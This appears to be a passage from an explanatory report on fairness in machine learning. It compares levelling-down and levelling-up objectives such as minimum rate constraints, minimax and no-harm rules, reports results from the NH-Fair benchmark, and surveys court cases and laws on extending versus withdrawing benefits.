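McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, this time treating the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged. Bias mitigation changed no predictions. Reject option classification narrowed the gap to 8.6 points by predicting success for more domestic students, but the share of unsuccessful domestic students it missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%. Choosing the group by its predicted success rate meant that reject option classification raised the disadvantaged group's rate, but it also missed more students who needed help, because nobody had settled whether a higher predicted rate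 was good for them.

Raising recall for both groups can still do harm. Recall here is the share of successful students whom the model predicts will succeed. To equalise recall between women and men, a third method raised it from 96.6% to 99.8% for women and from 93.1% to 99.5% for men. Both groups improved by the usual measure and the gap almost vanished, but the method achieved this by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of unsuccessful students wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% among women and from 40.6% to 73.4% among men.

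The figures come from a replica and may not match those from the college's own system. The researchers' implementations treated small groups as disadvantaged ones, so the study doesn't show that everyone who uses these methods makes the same error. The college also counts a transfer to another institution as a failure, so some of the students the model missed may have needed no help. McConvey and colleagues add that evidence is limited that acting on such warnings keeps students enrolled. If advisers' calls do little good, a missing flag harms a student less than a reader might infer from these figures, and the stigma of an unnecessary flag matters more.

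## Objectives that fix the direction in advance

A parity penalty rewards the lender as much for refusing people in group A as for approving people in group B. A developer can remove the reward for refusals by freezing A's rate inside the penalty or by applying a fairness method to B alone, but both approaches still measure B against A. The objectives in this section either drop that comparison or limit what the lender may do to A in order to satisfy it.

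### Minimum rate constraints

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a floor, which they call a minimum rate constraint. The developer picks a measure, such as the positive rate or recall, and a level t, then looks for the most accurate model for which

rate of group g ≥ t, for every group g

If a positive decision is a burden, the objective sets a ceiling on the rate of positive decisions instead of a floor. The welfare agency that flags 10% of B and 5% of A could set a ceiling of 5%, and it would then gain nothing by flagging more people in A.

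Suppose the lender has a separate threshold for each group and enough money, and changes no more decisions than the floor requires.

| Floor on the positive rate | Approved in A (of 600) | Approved in B (of 400) | Total | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or lower | 360 (60%) | 120 (30%) | 480 | 30 points |
| 48% | 360 (60%) | 192 (48%) | 552 | 12 points |
| 60% | 360 (60%) | 240 (60%) | 600 | 0 |
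| 80% | 480 (80%) | 320 (80%) | 800 | 0 |
| 100% | 600 (100%) | 400 (100%) | 1,000 | 0 |

Group A never loses loans under this constraint, because its approval rate is either already above the floor or has to rise to reach it. But the floor can require going past parity, and an extreme floor makes the lender approve everyone.

Mittelstadt and colleagues compared two fairness objectives on the Adult census data. They adjusted each group's threshold separately to produce a range of classifiers, then discarded any that another classifier beat on both accuracy and fairness. When "fairness" meant a small gap in positive rates, the advantaged group's rate kept falling as the gap narrowed. When it meant a high minimum rate, the lower rate rose until it met the higher one, and then both rose together. They found the same pattern for the true negative rate and for recall, though for recall fewer than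 ten classifiers remained because so few people in the data earn over $50,000.

Accuracy fell steeply as the minimum positive rate approached 100%, because a model that predicts a high income for everyone is right less than 25% of the time.

The plots use training data, which the researchers preferred because test data would have added noise. They therefore show how the constraint changes rates the developer can adjust directly, not how well a floor holds for new people. A recall floor could fail badly for new people. For example, the large image networks that Zietlow and colleagues described make almost no mistakes in training, so they would meet nearly any recall floor on their training images but might miss it on new ones.

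The researchers also compared three ways of raising women's positive rate on the same data. Ordinary parity raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. Full levelling up raised the women's rate to the men's original rate. Partial levelling up raised the women's rate only as far as ordinary parity had, and left the men's rate unchanged. Partial levelling up preserved the most accuracy, and only ordinary parity made the model less accurate for men.

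The ranking is the same in the earlier example with a ten-point gap, where partial levelling up adds 1.44 mistakes, ordinary parity adds 2.4 and full levelling up adds 4.0.

A floor protects A less well when money is short. With exactly 480 loans and a floor of 45%, the lender must give B 180 loans, which leaves 300 for A, or 50%. The lender cannot meet a floor above 48% for both groups. Hertweck and colleagues recount an example from philosophy in which ten people each need five units of food to survive, but there are only forty units. If each person gets four units, everyone dies. Giving five units to as many people as possible saves eight, but a rule that everyone must have enough doesn't determine which eight.

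The result also changes if the lender must use one threshold for everybody. With the bell-curve scores from earlier, lowering the threshold until B's approval rate rises to 60% raises A's to about 85%. The lender then makes about 750 loans, and a gap of about 25 points remains.

Requiring a minimum approval rate for each group is closest to sufficientarianism, the moral view that everyone should have enough, applied to groups instead of individuals. Sufficientarians can accept the gap that remains once every group reaches the minimum, but they would worry about defaults, since a loan that ruins the borrower still counts toward the minimum.

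### Minimax objectives

A developer who doesn't want to name a floor can try to improve the position of whichever group is worst off. A minimax objective does this by minimising the largest burden:

minimise the larger of (burden of A, burden of B)

Valdrighi and colleagues use an objective of this kind, which they found never lowers either group's approval rate. They measure the burden as either the refusal rate or the rate of wrongful refusals, and add it to the lender's loss with a weight, like an ordinary fairness penalty. They call the objective Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged.

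The guarantee assumes that each group has its own threshold. It holds because only the higher of the two refusal rates enters the objective, so while the lender refuses 70% of B and 40% of A, refusing more people in A gains nothing. In the ten-point example, if each percentage point of unfairness counts as much as 0.48 expected mistakes, a penalty on the gap closes it by raising A's threshold from 0.50 to 0.54 and lowering B's to 0.44. The same weight on the worst group's refusal rate also lowers B's threshold to 0.44 but leaves A's at 0.50. At a weight of 0.80, B's threshold falls to 0.40 and its approval rate matches A's. Any heavier weight raises both approval rates together, as the floor did on the Adult data.

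Many minimax methods use the error rate instead, which changes the result. In A, the lender wrongly refuses 80 people and makes 40 loans that default, so its error rate is 120/600, or 20%. In B, it wrongly refuses 100 people and makes 20 loans that default, so its error rate is 120/400, or 30%. If the lender raises B's approvals to 240 and half of the new borrowers repay, it makes 60 fewer wrongful refusals and 60 more bad loans. B's error rate is still 30%, so levelling up B's approvals does not improve a minimax objective based on errors.

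The minimax objective also doesn't protect A. The lender could make 60 more mistakes in A, bringing its error rate to 30%, without changing the maximum. Hertweck and colleagues describe a version that prevents this by also requiring Pareto efficiency, which rules out a model if another would improve one group's accuracy without reducing the worst group's. Even that version can lower A's accuracy when both groups share a model. If refitting the model takes B's error rate from 30% to 25% and A's from 20% to 25%, the refitted model is better under the minimax objective. But A's loss is needed for B's gain here, so this isn't pure levelling down.

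When resources are scarce, helping the worst-off group usually means taking from the other group. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) shows that the split depends on whether the rule counts everyone in a group or only those with the target property. Suppose a lender knows exactly who would repay and has money for 300 loans. Equal opportunity gives loans to half of the people who would repay in each group, which is 200 in A and 100 in B. A minimax rule based on the share of the whole group who get a loan and repay it gives loans to 30% of each group, which is 180 in A and 120 in B. Equal opportunity gives A more loans than the minimax rule does because a larger share of A's members would repay.

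An objective based on group averages can also prioritize the wrong people. Hertweck and colleagues describe a hypothetical case where the worst-off individuals belong to a group that does fairly well on average. A minimax rule would help the group with the lower average instead, even if nobody in that group is as badly off. They suggest comparing the worst-off 5% of each group, which is closer to the concern for the worst-off person that motivates the theory.

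A softer alternative is to add up both groups' results and give the worse one extra weight, in line with prioritarianism. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Joachim Baumann's doctoral thesis, writes this as

maximise k × (average utility of the worse-off group) + (average utility of the better-off group), with k above 1

When groups differ in size, the formula can create a new gap in favor of the smaller one. With 480 loans and approval as the utility, one loan adds 1/400 to B's average but only 1/600 to A's. If k is 1.2, then under the formula the lender should keep moving loans to B after the groups are equal, until all 400 people in B have a loan and only 80 in A do. Weighting each group by its size, or setting k above 1.5, prevents this.

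### No-harm conditions

A no-harm condition compares each group with its own result under a baseline model, usually one that the developer trained without any fairness requirement:

error of group g under the new model ≤ error of group g under the baseline, for every group g

The condition applies the Pareto principle to groups by ruling out any model that leaves a group worse off than under the baseline model. The baseline itself meets this requirement, so a developer has to combine the condition with another goal, such as making the gap between groups as small as possible.

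If the veto applies to approvals, A must keep at least 360 and B at least 120. A lender with money to spare can close the gap by approving 120 more people in B. If the lender has exactly 480 loans, every additional loan to B would have to come from A, so the 30-point gap is permanent. The same veto would block the eye transplants between twins that Parfit was inclined to defend.

Avoiding harm therefore tends to require a larger budget. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) estimated how much larger for environmental policy, comparing areas with more and less poverty. Its fair policy reduced the benefit to the low-poverty group. The fair policy needed a budget of at least 30% to guarantee that group the benefit it would get from a welfare-maximising policy with a 20% budget, and at least 60% to match one with a 50% budget. For the lender, the equivalent is increasing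 the number of loans from 480 to 600.

A veto on errors only partly protects loan applicants, because a model can refuse more of them without making more errors. Suppose a new model refuses 80 more people in group A, of whom 40 would have defaulted and 40 would have repaid. Group A still has 120 errors, so the model passes, but the group's approval rate has fallen from 60% to 47% and its recall from 80% to 70%.

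### The NH-Fair benchmark

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) introduces NH-Fair, the largest test of no-harm conditions on images. It uses seven datasets. Four contain pictures of people, with tasks such as recognising wavy hair, and two contain images of skin lesions that may be malignant. The seventh, Waterbirds, has no demographic groups and tests whether a model confuses a bird with its background.

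The researchers tuned the baseline unusually carefully. They trained ordinary models with many settings, noted the best result for each group, and chose the model that came closest to achieving both. They then tuned 13 other methods as carefully and sorted the resulting models by how each group's accuracy had changed, or its AUC, the ranking measure, for the skin lesions. For each method and dataset, they looked first for a model that improved results for both groups. If they found none, they looked for one that helped the disadvantaged group at the other's expense, and only then considered models that made both worse. The search used more than 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

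Having chosen the models on one set of images, they checked them on another. The table counts datasets by the result of that check.

| Method | Both groups better | Disadvantaged better, advantaged worse | Both worse | Advantaged better, disadvantaged worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment, which randomly distorts training images | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL, which learns similar representations across groups | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
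| GroupDRO, which minimises the worst group's loss | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| GapReg, which penalises the gap | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| All 13 methods | 29 | 9 | 39 | 13 |

GroupDRO, the minimax method, did hardly better than the gap penalty. In five of the seven datasets, the worst-served group did worse under GroupDRO than under the baseline. Some of these losses were tiny, such as a drop in accuracy from 64.25% to 64.07% on one dataset, which may be chance. Still, an objective that rewards only improvements for the worst-served group doesn't guarantee that the group will do better on new images.

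The same problem affects the no-harm check. DFR, a method that retrains only a network's last layer, improved results for both groups in all seven datasets on the images used to select the models, but in only two on the test images. A developer who promises that no group will do worse should therefore test that promise on data not used to choose the model.

Tan and colleagues recommend trying data augmentation such as RandAugment, which wasn't designed for fairness, before any specialised method. RandAugment passed the no-harm check on all seven datasets, but the gap in accuracy or AUC between groups grew on five of them. On FairFace, a set of face photographs, the gap grew from 0.87 to 1.44 points while the worst group's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 67.7%. The benchmark labels this result "fairness without harm", though "without harm" describes it better than "fairness" does. Someone who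 cares about welfare should welcome the result even though a strict egalitarian should not.

The researchers also tested models that process both images and text, asking them questions such as whether the person in a photo has wavy hair. On CelebA, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had a smaller gap than the baseline, 4.5 points against 6.8. But its accuracy for the worse-served group was 72%, compared with the baseline's 84%, so anyone choosing by the gap would pick the model that is worse for both groups. On UTKFace, where the task is to recognise gender, the same Gemma model was more accurate than the baseline for both groups and had a smaller gap.

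Larger models were usually more accurate but not reliably more equal. Between the smallest and largest versions, the average gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points in the LLaVA family and fell from 10.5 to 3.2 in the Gemma family. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones. They were also used as released, without training on the tasks, whereas the baseline was trained on labelled examples of each task.

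### Equality with a baseline

A no-harm condition by itself allows the gap to stay. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022), an earlier paper behind a chapter of Baumann's thesis, suggests keeping the demand for equality and adding a floor for each group:

utility of A = utility of B, and utility of g ≥ its utility with no fairness requirement, for each group g

The idea must be that no group may be "worse off" than without the requirement. The sentence that introduces it has "better off", but also describes the condition as making levelling down impossible. The resulting form of egalitarianism accepts only equal outcomes that no group could object to on its own behalf.

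For approval rates, this lets the lender choose any common rate from 60% upwards, and a rate near the bottom of that range would normally be the most accurate. A lender with 480 loans cannot meet both requirements. It must give up either equality, which brings back the no-harm condition, or A's floor, which brings back the two-way adjustment. Whoever writes the objective should specify in advance which requirement to drop.

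The combination can be impossible even when money is plentiful, if utility depends on more than approval. With the credit-score changes from the last section, 75 points for a repaid loan and −150 for a default, the original loans raise A's average score by 30 points and B's by about 11. Suppose 30 of the 40 best remaining applicants in B would repay. Lending to all 40 brings B's average gain to about 13 points, and if everyone after them has less than a two-thirds chance of repaying, further loans reduce it. B can't reach 30, so the gains can be equalised only by lowering A's.

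The table shows what each objective does to approvals when the lender makes as few changes as possible.

| Objective, applied to approvals | With money to spare | With exactly 480 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 48% | A 60%, B 48% | A 48%, B 48% |
| Floor of 60% | A 60%, B 60% | Impossible |
| Minimax on refusals, ignoring accuracy | A 100%, B 100% | A 48%, B 48% |
| No harm, then the smallest gap | A 60%, B 60% | A 60%, B 30% |
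| Equality with a baseline | A 60%, B 60% | Impossible |

None of these objectives makes anyone in group A worse off when there is money to spare. Under a fixed budget, their results differ widely, and two of them lead to the same 48% as an ordinary parity penalty.

### What someone still has to choose

These objectives settle whether the lender may lower A, but they move the value judgement elsewhere, most visibly to the level of the floor. A lender that chooses 30% has adopted a minimum rate constraint and changed nothing. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that neither full nor partial levelling up is obviously right, and think the choice requires a local discussion of how much harm is acceptable. That is reasonable, but it means that any floor needs a good argument for its level. In cancer screening, doctors could base that argument on the number of missed tumours that a different screening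 programme would prevent. It is much harder to say what share of a group is entitled to a loan.

A floor also requires a decision about what it applies to. Hertweck and colleagues point out that "levelling up", like "equality", names a family of criteria until someone specifies what is to be levelled up or made equal. A floor could apply to approvals, recall, average welfare or the share of people with enough to live on, and these can conflict. If 100 is the least anyone can live on, consider two groups. In the first, 95% of people have 101 and the rest have 50, for an average of 98.5. In the second, 95% have 99 and the rest have 150, for an average of 101.6. The second group meets a floor of 100 on the average, even though almost everyone in it has too little, and the first does not. A floor on the share of people who have at least 100 would favour the first group instead.

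*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* gives a medical example in which the wrong measure can hurt the group it is supposed to help. A drug cures a cancer but gives some patients severe side effects. The example scores an untreated year as −0.4, a cure without side effects as 0 and a cure with them as −0.8, so treatment is worth having only for patients with at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. The hospital treats exactly those patients, and a smaller share of minority patients qualifies. Equalizing treatment rates could mean treating minority patients with a 45% chance, whose expected score would fall from −0.40 to −0.44, or refusing majority patients with a 55% chance, who would lose just as much. A floor on the treatment rate would spare the majority but still harm the minority. A minimax objective on the patients' actual welfare would leave the hospital's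 policy unchanged.

No-harm rules depend just as heavily on the baseline. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser, learning rate and starting weights noticeably affects both accuracy and the gap between groups, so a developer can make the no-harm condition easier to meet by tuning the baseline badly. There may also be several defensible baselines. If loan officers approved 50% of group A before the lender bought a model that approves 60%, then cutting A's approval rate back to 50% harms the group relative to the model but not relative to the officers.

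A no-harm rule protects a group's baseline whether or not the group was entitled to it. When the lender corrected the false records that had hidden late payments in A, A's approvals fell from 360 to 320. A no-harm rule on approvals would have forbidden the correction. So would one on errors if the lender kept counting errors against the false records, because each of the 40 refusals would count as a new error. A floor of 48% would have allowed the correction, because A's approval rate would still be 53%. This is a good reason to prefer floors wherever the advantaged group's position may be partly due to past injustice. The case for a no-harm rule is much stronger in cancer detection, where patients have a claim to the care they already receive.

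Finally, each of these objectives protects only the groups it lists. The 400 people in B might include 200 younger applicants, of whom the lender approves 90, and 200 older ones, of whom it approves 30. A floor of 48% for B requires 192 approvals. If the younger applicants have better scores, the lender can meet the floor by approving 72 more of them, which raises their rate to 81% and leaves the older applicants at 15%. With a 48% floor for each age group, the lender would approve 96 people in each, for the same total. A no-harm rule for B as a whole has the same weakness, because the lender could approve 60 more younger applicants and refuse all 30 older ones it had previously accepted, and B's approval rate would still rise.

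## How courts choose between extending and withdrawing a benefit

Judges faced the choice between levelling up and levelling down long before developers did. When a law gives one group a benefit and unlawfully denies it to another, a court can extend the benefit to the excluded group or withdraw it from everyone. American constitutional law allows both. Other bodies of law forbid withdrawal or allow it only later.

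### Jackson's swimming pools

In 1962 the city of Jackson, Mississippi, ran four swimming pools for white residents and one for Black residents. After a federal court declared its segregated facilities unconstitutional, the city opened its parks, zoo, golf courses and auditoriums to everyone. But it closed the four pools it owned and gave up its lease on the fifth. Black residents sued to make the city reopen the pools, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, five to four, in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971).

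Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the Constitution doesn't oblige a city to run pools, and that closing them treated Black and white residents alike. The residents argued that the council had acted to avoid integration. Black answered that courts can't reliably tell why a group of legislators voted as they did. He added that if a court struck down a law because of the legislators' bad motives, they could pass it again for better reasons. He also pointed to evidence that the council thought integrated pools would be unsafe and uneconomic.

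Justice Byron White, dissenting, saw the pool closures as an official statement that Black people were unfit to associate with white people. He rejected the defense that white residents had lost access to the pools too.

Some residents could still swim. The YMCA owned the fifth pool and kept it open, apparently for white people only, and a mostly Black college ran another former city pool for its students and their guests. The majority counted only pools the city ran, so it compared zero pools for white residents with zero for Black residents. An audit of one lender would similarly miss a difference between groups if the people it refuses in group A can easily borrow elsewhere and those in group B can't.

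According to Eisenberg (1986), two decisions in 1976 and 1977 undermined the view in *Palmer v. Thompson* that motive is irrelevant. A city that closed its pools for racial reasons would be easier to challenge today, but those decisions didn't make withdrawing a benefit unlawful in itself.

### A right to equal treatment, but not to the benefit

Robert Mathews, a retired postal worker, applied in December 1977 for a Social Security benefit based on his wife's career. The benefit was $153.30 a month, but the government deducted his $573 postal pension and paid him nothing. A woman in his position would have received the full benefit.

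The difference came from a transitional rule. Until 1977, wives got this benefit automatically, while husbands had to prove that they depended on their wives for half their support. After the Supreme Court struck down that test, Congress feared the cost of paying the newly eligible men. Social Security Administration staff reported estimates of up to $500 million a year. Congress therefore began deducting government pensions from the benefit. For five years it exempted people who would have qualified under the old rules, which brought back the dependency test for men only.

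Congress also specified that if a court found the exemption unlawful, nobody would get it, so Mathews could win his case and still receive nothing. A district judge called this an "adroit attempt" to discourage lawsuits and struck the clause down.

In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), a unanimous Supreme Court held that Mathews could challenge a rule that favored women, even if winning would only take the advantage away from them. The Court reasoned that he had a right to rules that didn't discriminate by sex without good reason, not to any particular sum. Because discrimination can mark people as inferior whether or not it costs them money, ending the women's advantage could remedy his injury.

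Mathews lost the case. The justices decided that the exemption was lawful because it protected people who had planned their retirement around the old rules. No woman lost her benefit, so *Heckler* supports withdrawal as a possible remedy but isn't an example of it. Its nearest counterpart in machine learning is an objective that specifies in advance that any gap will be closed by lowering the advantaged group.

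### Twenty days short

Luis Ramón Morales-Santana was born in the Dominican Republic in 1962 to an American father and a Dominican mother who weren't married. At the time, an unmarried American father could pass on his citizenship only if he had spent ten years in the United States before the birth, at least five of them after turning 14, while an unmarried American mother needed one year. Morales-Santana's father had left Puerto Rico 20 days too early to qualify. When the government tried to deport Morales-Santana after criminal convictions, he argued that the rule for mothers should have applied to his father.

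In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for six of the eight justices who took part, agreed that the law discriminated by sex. She traced it to the old assumption that an unmarried mother is her child's natural and sole guardian. She wrote that extending a benefit is ordinarily the right remedy, but the Court withdrew this one instead. From then on, children born to unmarried American mothers would face the longer requirement, which Congress had already cut to five years, so the ruling did not help Morales-Santana. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of the case, the Court left Congress to choose a uniform rule.

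Ginsburg based the remedy on legislative intent, asking what Congress would have done had it known that it couldn't treat mothers and fathers differently. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2017), when the benefit is an exception to a general rule, courts consider how committed the legislature was to the rule and how much extending the exception would disrupt the rest of the statute. Both considerations favoured withdrawal here. Married parents also had to meet the longer requirement, so a one-year rule for all unmarried parents would have disadvantaged the children of married couples. Avoiding that would have meant giving everyone the exception, which would have eliminated the general rule.

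The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in a 2020 free-speech case, *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants*. Federal law banned automated calls to mobile phones but exempted calls to collect government debts. The consultants proved that the exemption unlawfully favoured one kind of speech. The Court removed the exemption and left the ban in place, so the consultants still couldn't make their calls.

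### Four assessments of withdrawal

Thomas, in *Leveling Down Gender Equality*, objects to that reliance on intent. The Court refused to defer to Congress on whether the discrimination was justified, then deferred to it on the remedy, even though Congress was the wrongdoer. She would have courts presume that a benefit must be extended unless this would unduly burden the defendant or third parties. Her objection also applies to a lender that uses accuracy to decide whether to raise the disadvantaged group or lower the advantaged one, if the lender's own past decisions wrongly created the gap.

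Brake makes the most developed case against treating extending and withdrawing a benefit as interchangeable remedies. She thinks courts look only at whether everyone ends up treated the same, and should also consider what message a withdrawal sends in its context. Her main example is Elisa Cazares, who was 15 and ranked first in her class at a school on the Tohono O'odham reservation in Arizona. The school kept her out of the National Honor Society because she was pregnant, unmarried and not living with the father. When a court ordered the school to include her in the induction ceremony, it cancelled the ceremony and left the society.

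Students then had equal access to the honour because none of them could receive it. In Brake's view, Cazares may have ended up worse off than before she sued, because the school had shown that it would rather honour nobody than honour her, and her classmates could blame her for their loss. People in her position can either put up with discrimination or challenge it and risk hurting others without helping themselves.

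Brake doesn't condemn every withdrawal, and her article discusses three examples that may not conflict with equality law. Her test is hard to apply because people disagree about what an official act expresses. White saw an insult in the closed pools, while the majority saw concern about safety and money. The test is even harder to apply to *Morales-Santana*, because ending the exception removed a stereotype about mothers from the law, but the man who had challenged the stereotype remained deportable.

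Huq (2022), in *The Discrete Charm of Leveling Down*, is more sympathetic to withdrawal. He argues that it can follow from equality itself, whereas most defenders treat it as a compromise between equality and respect for legislatures. In his view, this is true whether equality law is meant to keep society from splitting into hostile groups or to break down hierarchies between them. If the aim is to break down hierarchies, removing a privilege that marks one group as superior could be progress even if nobody gains materially, much as relational egalitarians argue.

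This is a plausible defence of some withdrawals, but it doesn't clearly cover *Morales-Santana*, the case that prompted it. Huq ends by wondering whether that case was rightly decided. He doubts that Ginsburg's wish for dialogue with Congress explains the remedy, since extending the benefit would have left Congress just as free to respond. He also thinks Congress was never likely to step in for foreign-born children with no representation and no wealthy lobby.

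Seidman (2020), in *The Ratchet Wreck*, calls the problem a "two-way ratchet" because a successful equality claim can raise the disadvantaged group's treatment or lower the advantaged group's. He finds that the Supreme Court has at various times held or implied that judges must level up, must level down, may do either, or should guess which one Congress would prefer. It has also rejected claims because a court could in theory level down. He attributes this inconsistency to the justices' failure to agree on why equality matters.

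Unlike Thomas, Seidman thinks a requirement of equality is meaningful only if the benefit can be withdrawn, even though withdrawing it seems irrational. If claimants could only gain, a right to equal treatment would be hard to distinguish from a right to the benefit. His diagnosis also applies to fairness penalties, because a developer who can't say what equality is for has no principled way to choose between raising one group and lowering the other.

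### Laws that restrict withdrawal

In 2018 the BBC cut the pay of some male journalists after reports that it paid women much less. Thomas points out that American law forbids this response. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires equal pay for men and women who do equal work, except where the difference is based on factors such as seniority. An employer that has broken this rule may not "reduce the wage rate of any employee" to comply.

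If men earn $30 an hour and women $25 for the same job, the employer has to raise the women's pay to $30 and can't settle on $27.50 for everyone. The Act therefore works like the objective that combines equality with a baseline, since wages must be equal and nobody's may be cut to make them equal. It also has the same weakness when money is short, because the employer can offer fewer jobs at the higher wage, and some people may not be hired as a result.

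The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, takes a middle course by extending the benefit until the law is changed. In Austria, Good Friday used to be a paid holiday only for members of a few churches. Markus Achatzi, who belonged to none of them, claimed extra pay for working that day. In *Cresco Investigation GmbH v Markus Achatzi* (2019), the court found religious discrimination and required private employers to give their other employees the holiday too, until Austria changed its law. Employees had to ask for the day off beforehand and could claim the extra pay if the employer refused.

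McCrea (2019) quotes the judges' instruction that a national court must set the discriminatory rule aside at once and give the disadvantaged group the same arrangements as the favoured one. The judges didn't ask which remedy the Austrian parliament would have preferred. The instruction applies only where there is a "valid point of reference", meaning a lawful arrangement to copy, which in this case was the favoured employees' holiday.

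The levelling up that followed the judgment of 22 January 2019 lasted only weeks. Eichmeyer and Andréewitch (2019) report that Austria's parliament repealed the special holiday in February. Parliament instead gave employees the right to choose the date of one day of their existing annual leave, so members of the favoured churches lost a holiday and nobody else gained one.

The same court had allowed such an outcome in a British pensions case, *Smith v Avdel Systems* (1994). Women in the company's scheme could retire on a full pension at 60 and men at 65, and the company raised the women's age to 65. The judges accepted this for future service, but men had to get pensions on the women's terms for the period when the scheme had been discriminating unlawfully. EU law therefore lets an employer or a parliament level down, but delay is expensive because the disadvantaged group is owed the better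 terms until the change.

### When the unequal treatment is a burden

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UK Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge if it couldn't deport them. The power didn't cover British suspects. In *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the power by eight to one. Most of the judges reasoned that British suspects also posed a threat, and that if the government could manage that threat without detaining them, it hadn't shown that it needed to detain foreigners.

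The judges couldn't strike down the statute, so they issued a declaration of incompatibility, a formal statement that a law breaches human rights, which leaves the law in force. Parliament could have treated British and foreign suspects equally by ending detention or by detaining British suspects as well. In 2005 it replaced detention with control orders, which could impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors on both groups. Foreign suspects moved from prison to restrictions at home, while British suspects became liable to restrictions they hadn't faced before.

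Lord Bingham, the senior judge, quoted US Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1949 that officials who can pick out a few people to bear a harsh law escape the political anger they would face if they imposed it on everyone. The argument could apply to a fraud detector that often accuses poor families. If it accused rich families just as often, the agency might repair it sooner. But that depends on the rich families knowing about the fault and having the power to get it fixed, and the agency would investigate many innocent people in the meantime.

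The table compares these approaches.

| Approach | What the disadvantaged group gets at first | Who can withdraw the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| US constitutional law, as in *Morales-Santana* | Whatever the court thinks the legislature would have chosen | The court or the legislature |
| US Equal Pay Act | The higher wage | Nobody, if the purpose is to comply |
| EU law, as in *Cresco* | The favoured group's treatment | Lawmakers or the employer, usually only for the future |
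| UK declaration of incompatibility | Nothing until Parliament acts | Parliament |

### Whether separate thresholds are legal

A lender that raises group B's approval rate to 60% or lowers group A's to 30% usually needs a different threshold for each group. If the groups are races or sexes, the law often forbids using different thresholds, whichever group's rate changes.

The clearest ban is in hiring, where the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits American employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to government job centres that had been reporting test results as percentiles within each racial group. In the earlier shortlist example, if A is men and B is women, and the model's score counts as an employment-related test, it is illegal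 for the recruiter either to take 12 points off every A score or to add 12 to every B score.

Discarding test scores can also be illegal. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. Candidates who had done well, nearly all of them white, sued and won 5–4 in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The majority held that an employer may discard results because of race only if it has strong evidence that keeping them would expose it to liability. This is hard to reconcile with *Palmer*, since the city had withdrawn the results from everyone. But the majority also said that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test.

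The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from treating applicants less favourably because of characteristics such as race or sex. A bank generally can't lower its threshold for women or raise it for men. The main exception lets lenders set up special programmes for people who would otherwise be refused credit or get it on worse terms. This permits a form of levelling up but not levelling down. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Act, moved to restrict these programmes.

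Public agencies also have to satisfy the Constitution. Social Security Administration staff set out the three tests that courts apply:

- A distinction by race must serve a compelling purpose that no less burdensome means could achieve.
- A distinction by sex must serve an important purpose and relate to it directly and substantially.
- Most other distinctions need only a rational link to a legitimate purpose.

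A court would almost certainly strike down a welfare agency's use of separate fraud thresholds for Black and white claimants, but it would probably uphold separate thresholds for two regions.

EU law also restricts separate thresholds. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ended an exemption that had let insurers use statistics to charge men and women different premiums. Employers may take some positive action, such as using sex to choose between equally qualified candidates if they also consider each person's circumstances. But *Abrahamsson* (2000) rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to adequately qualified candidates from the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified ones. A lower threshold for one sex would resemble that rule. The EU's AI Act allows some use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but this permission does not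 extend to separate thresholds.

These bans push developers towards models that don't use group membership when they make decisions. Such models can close a gap through indirect clues, but this disadvantages some people in B. A simple model may narrow the gap only by lowering outcomes for both groups. A ban on unequal treatment can therefore make levelling up harder. The safest legal route is usually to find better information about everyone. If records of rent payments show that many refused applicants in B are reliable, the lender can approve them under the same threshold as everyone else.

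### US disparate-impact policy in late 2026

The doctrine of disparate impact has given American companies a legal reason to look for gaps between groups, even unintended ones. Under this doctrine, a neutral policy can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group more than others. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, explains that workers have had to show that a particular policy causes a significant disparity. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but the workers can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

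This test differs from demographic parity because a large gap can be lawful if the employer has no good alternative. An employer can also lose a case without anyone having to equalise the rates.

The Trump administration has spent 2025 and 2026 dismantling federal enforcement of the doctrine. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to stop relying on it as far as the law allowed. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, said that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) hiring guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued that liability for effects alone pressures employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, an employer should only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and any alternative must serve that purpose equally well.

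Other agencies moved the same way:

- The Transportation Department said in June that it was rescinding its rule against unintentional discrimination, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The Education Department followed in July. Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, notes that the standard had mattered most for school discipline, where Black students are more likely to be suspended or expelled.
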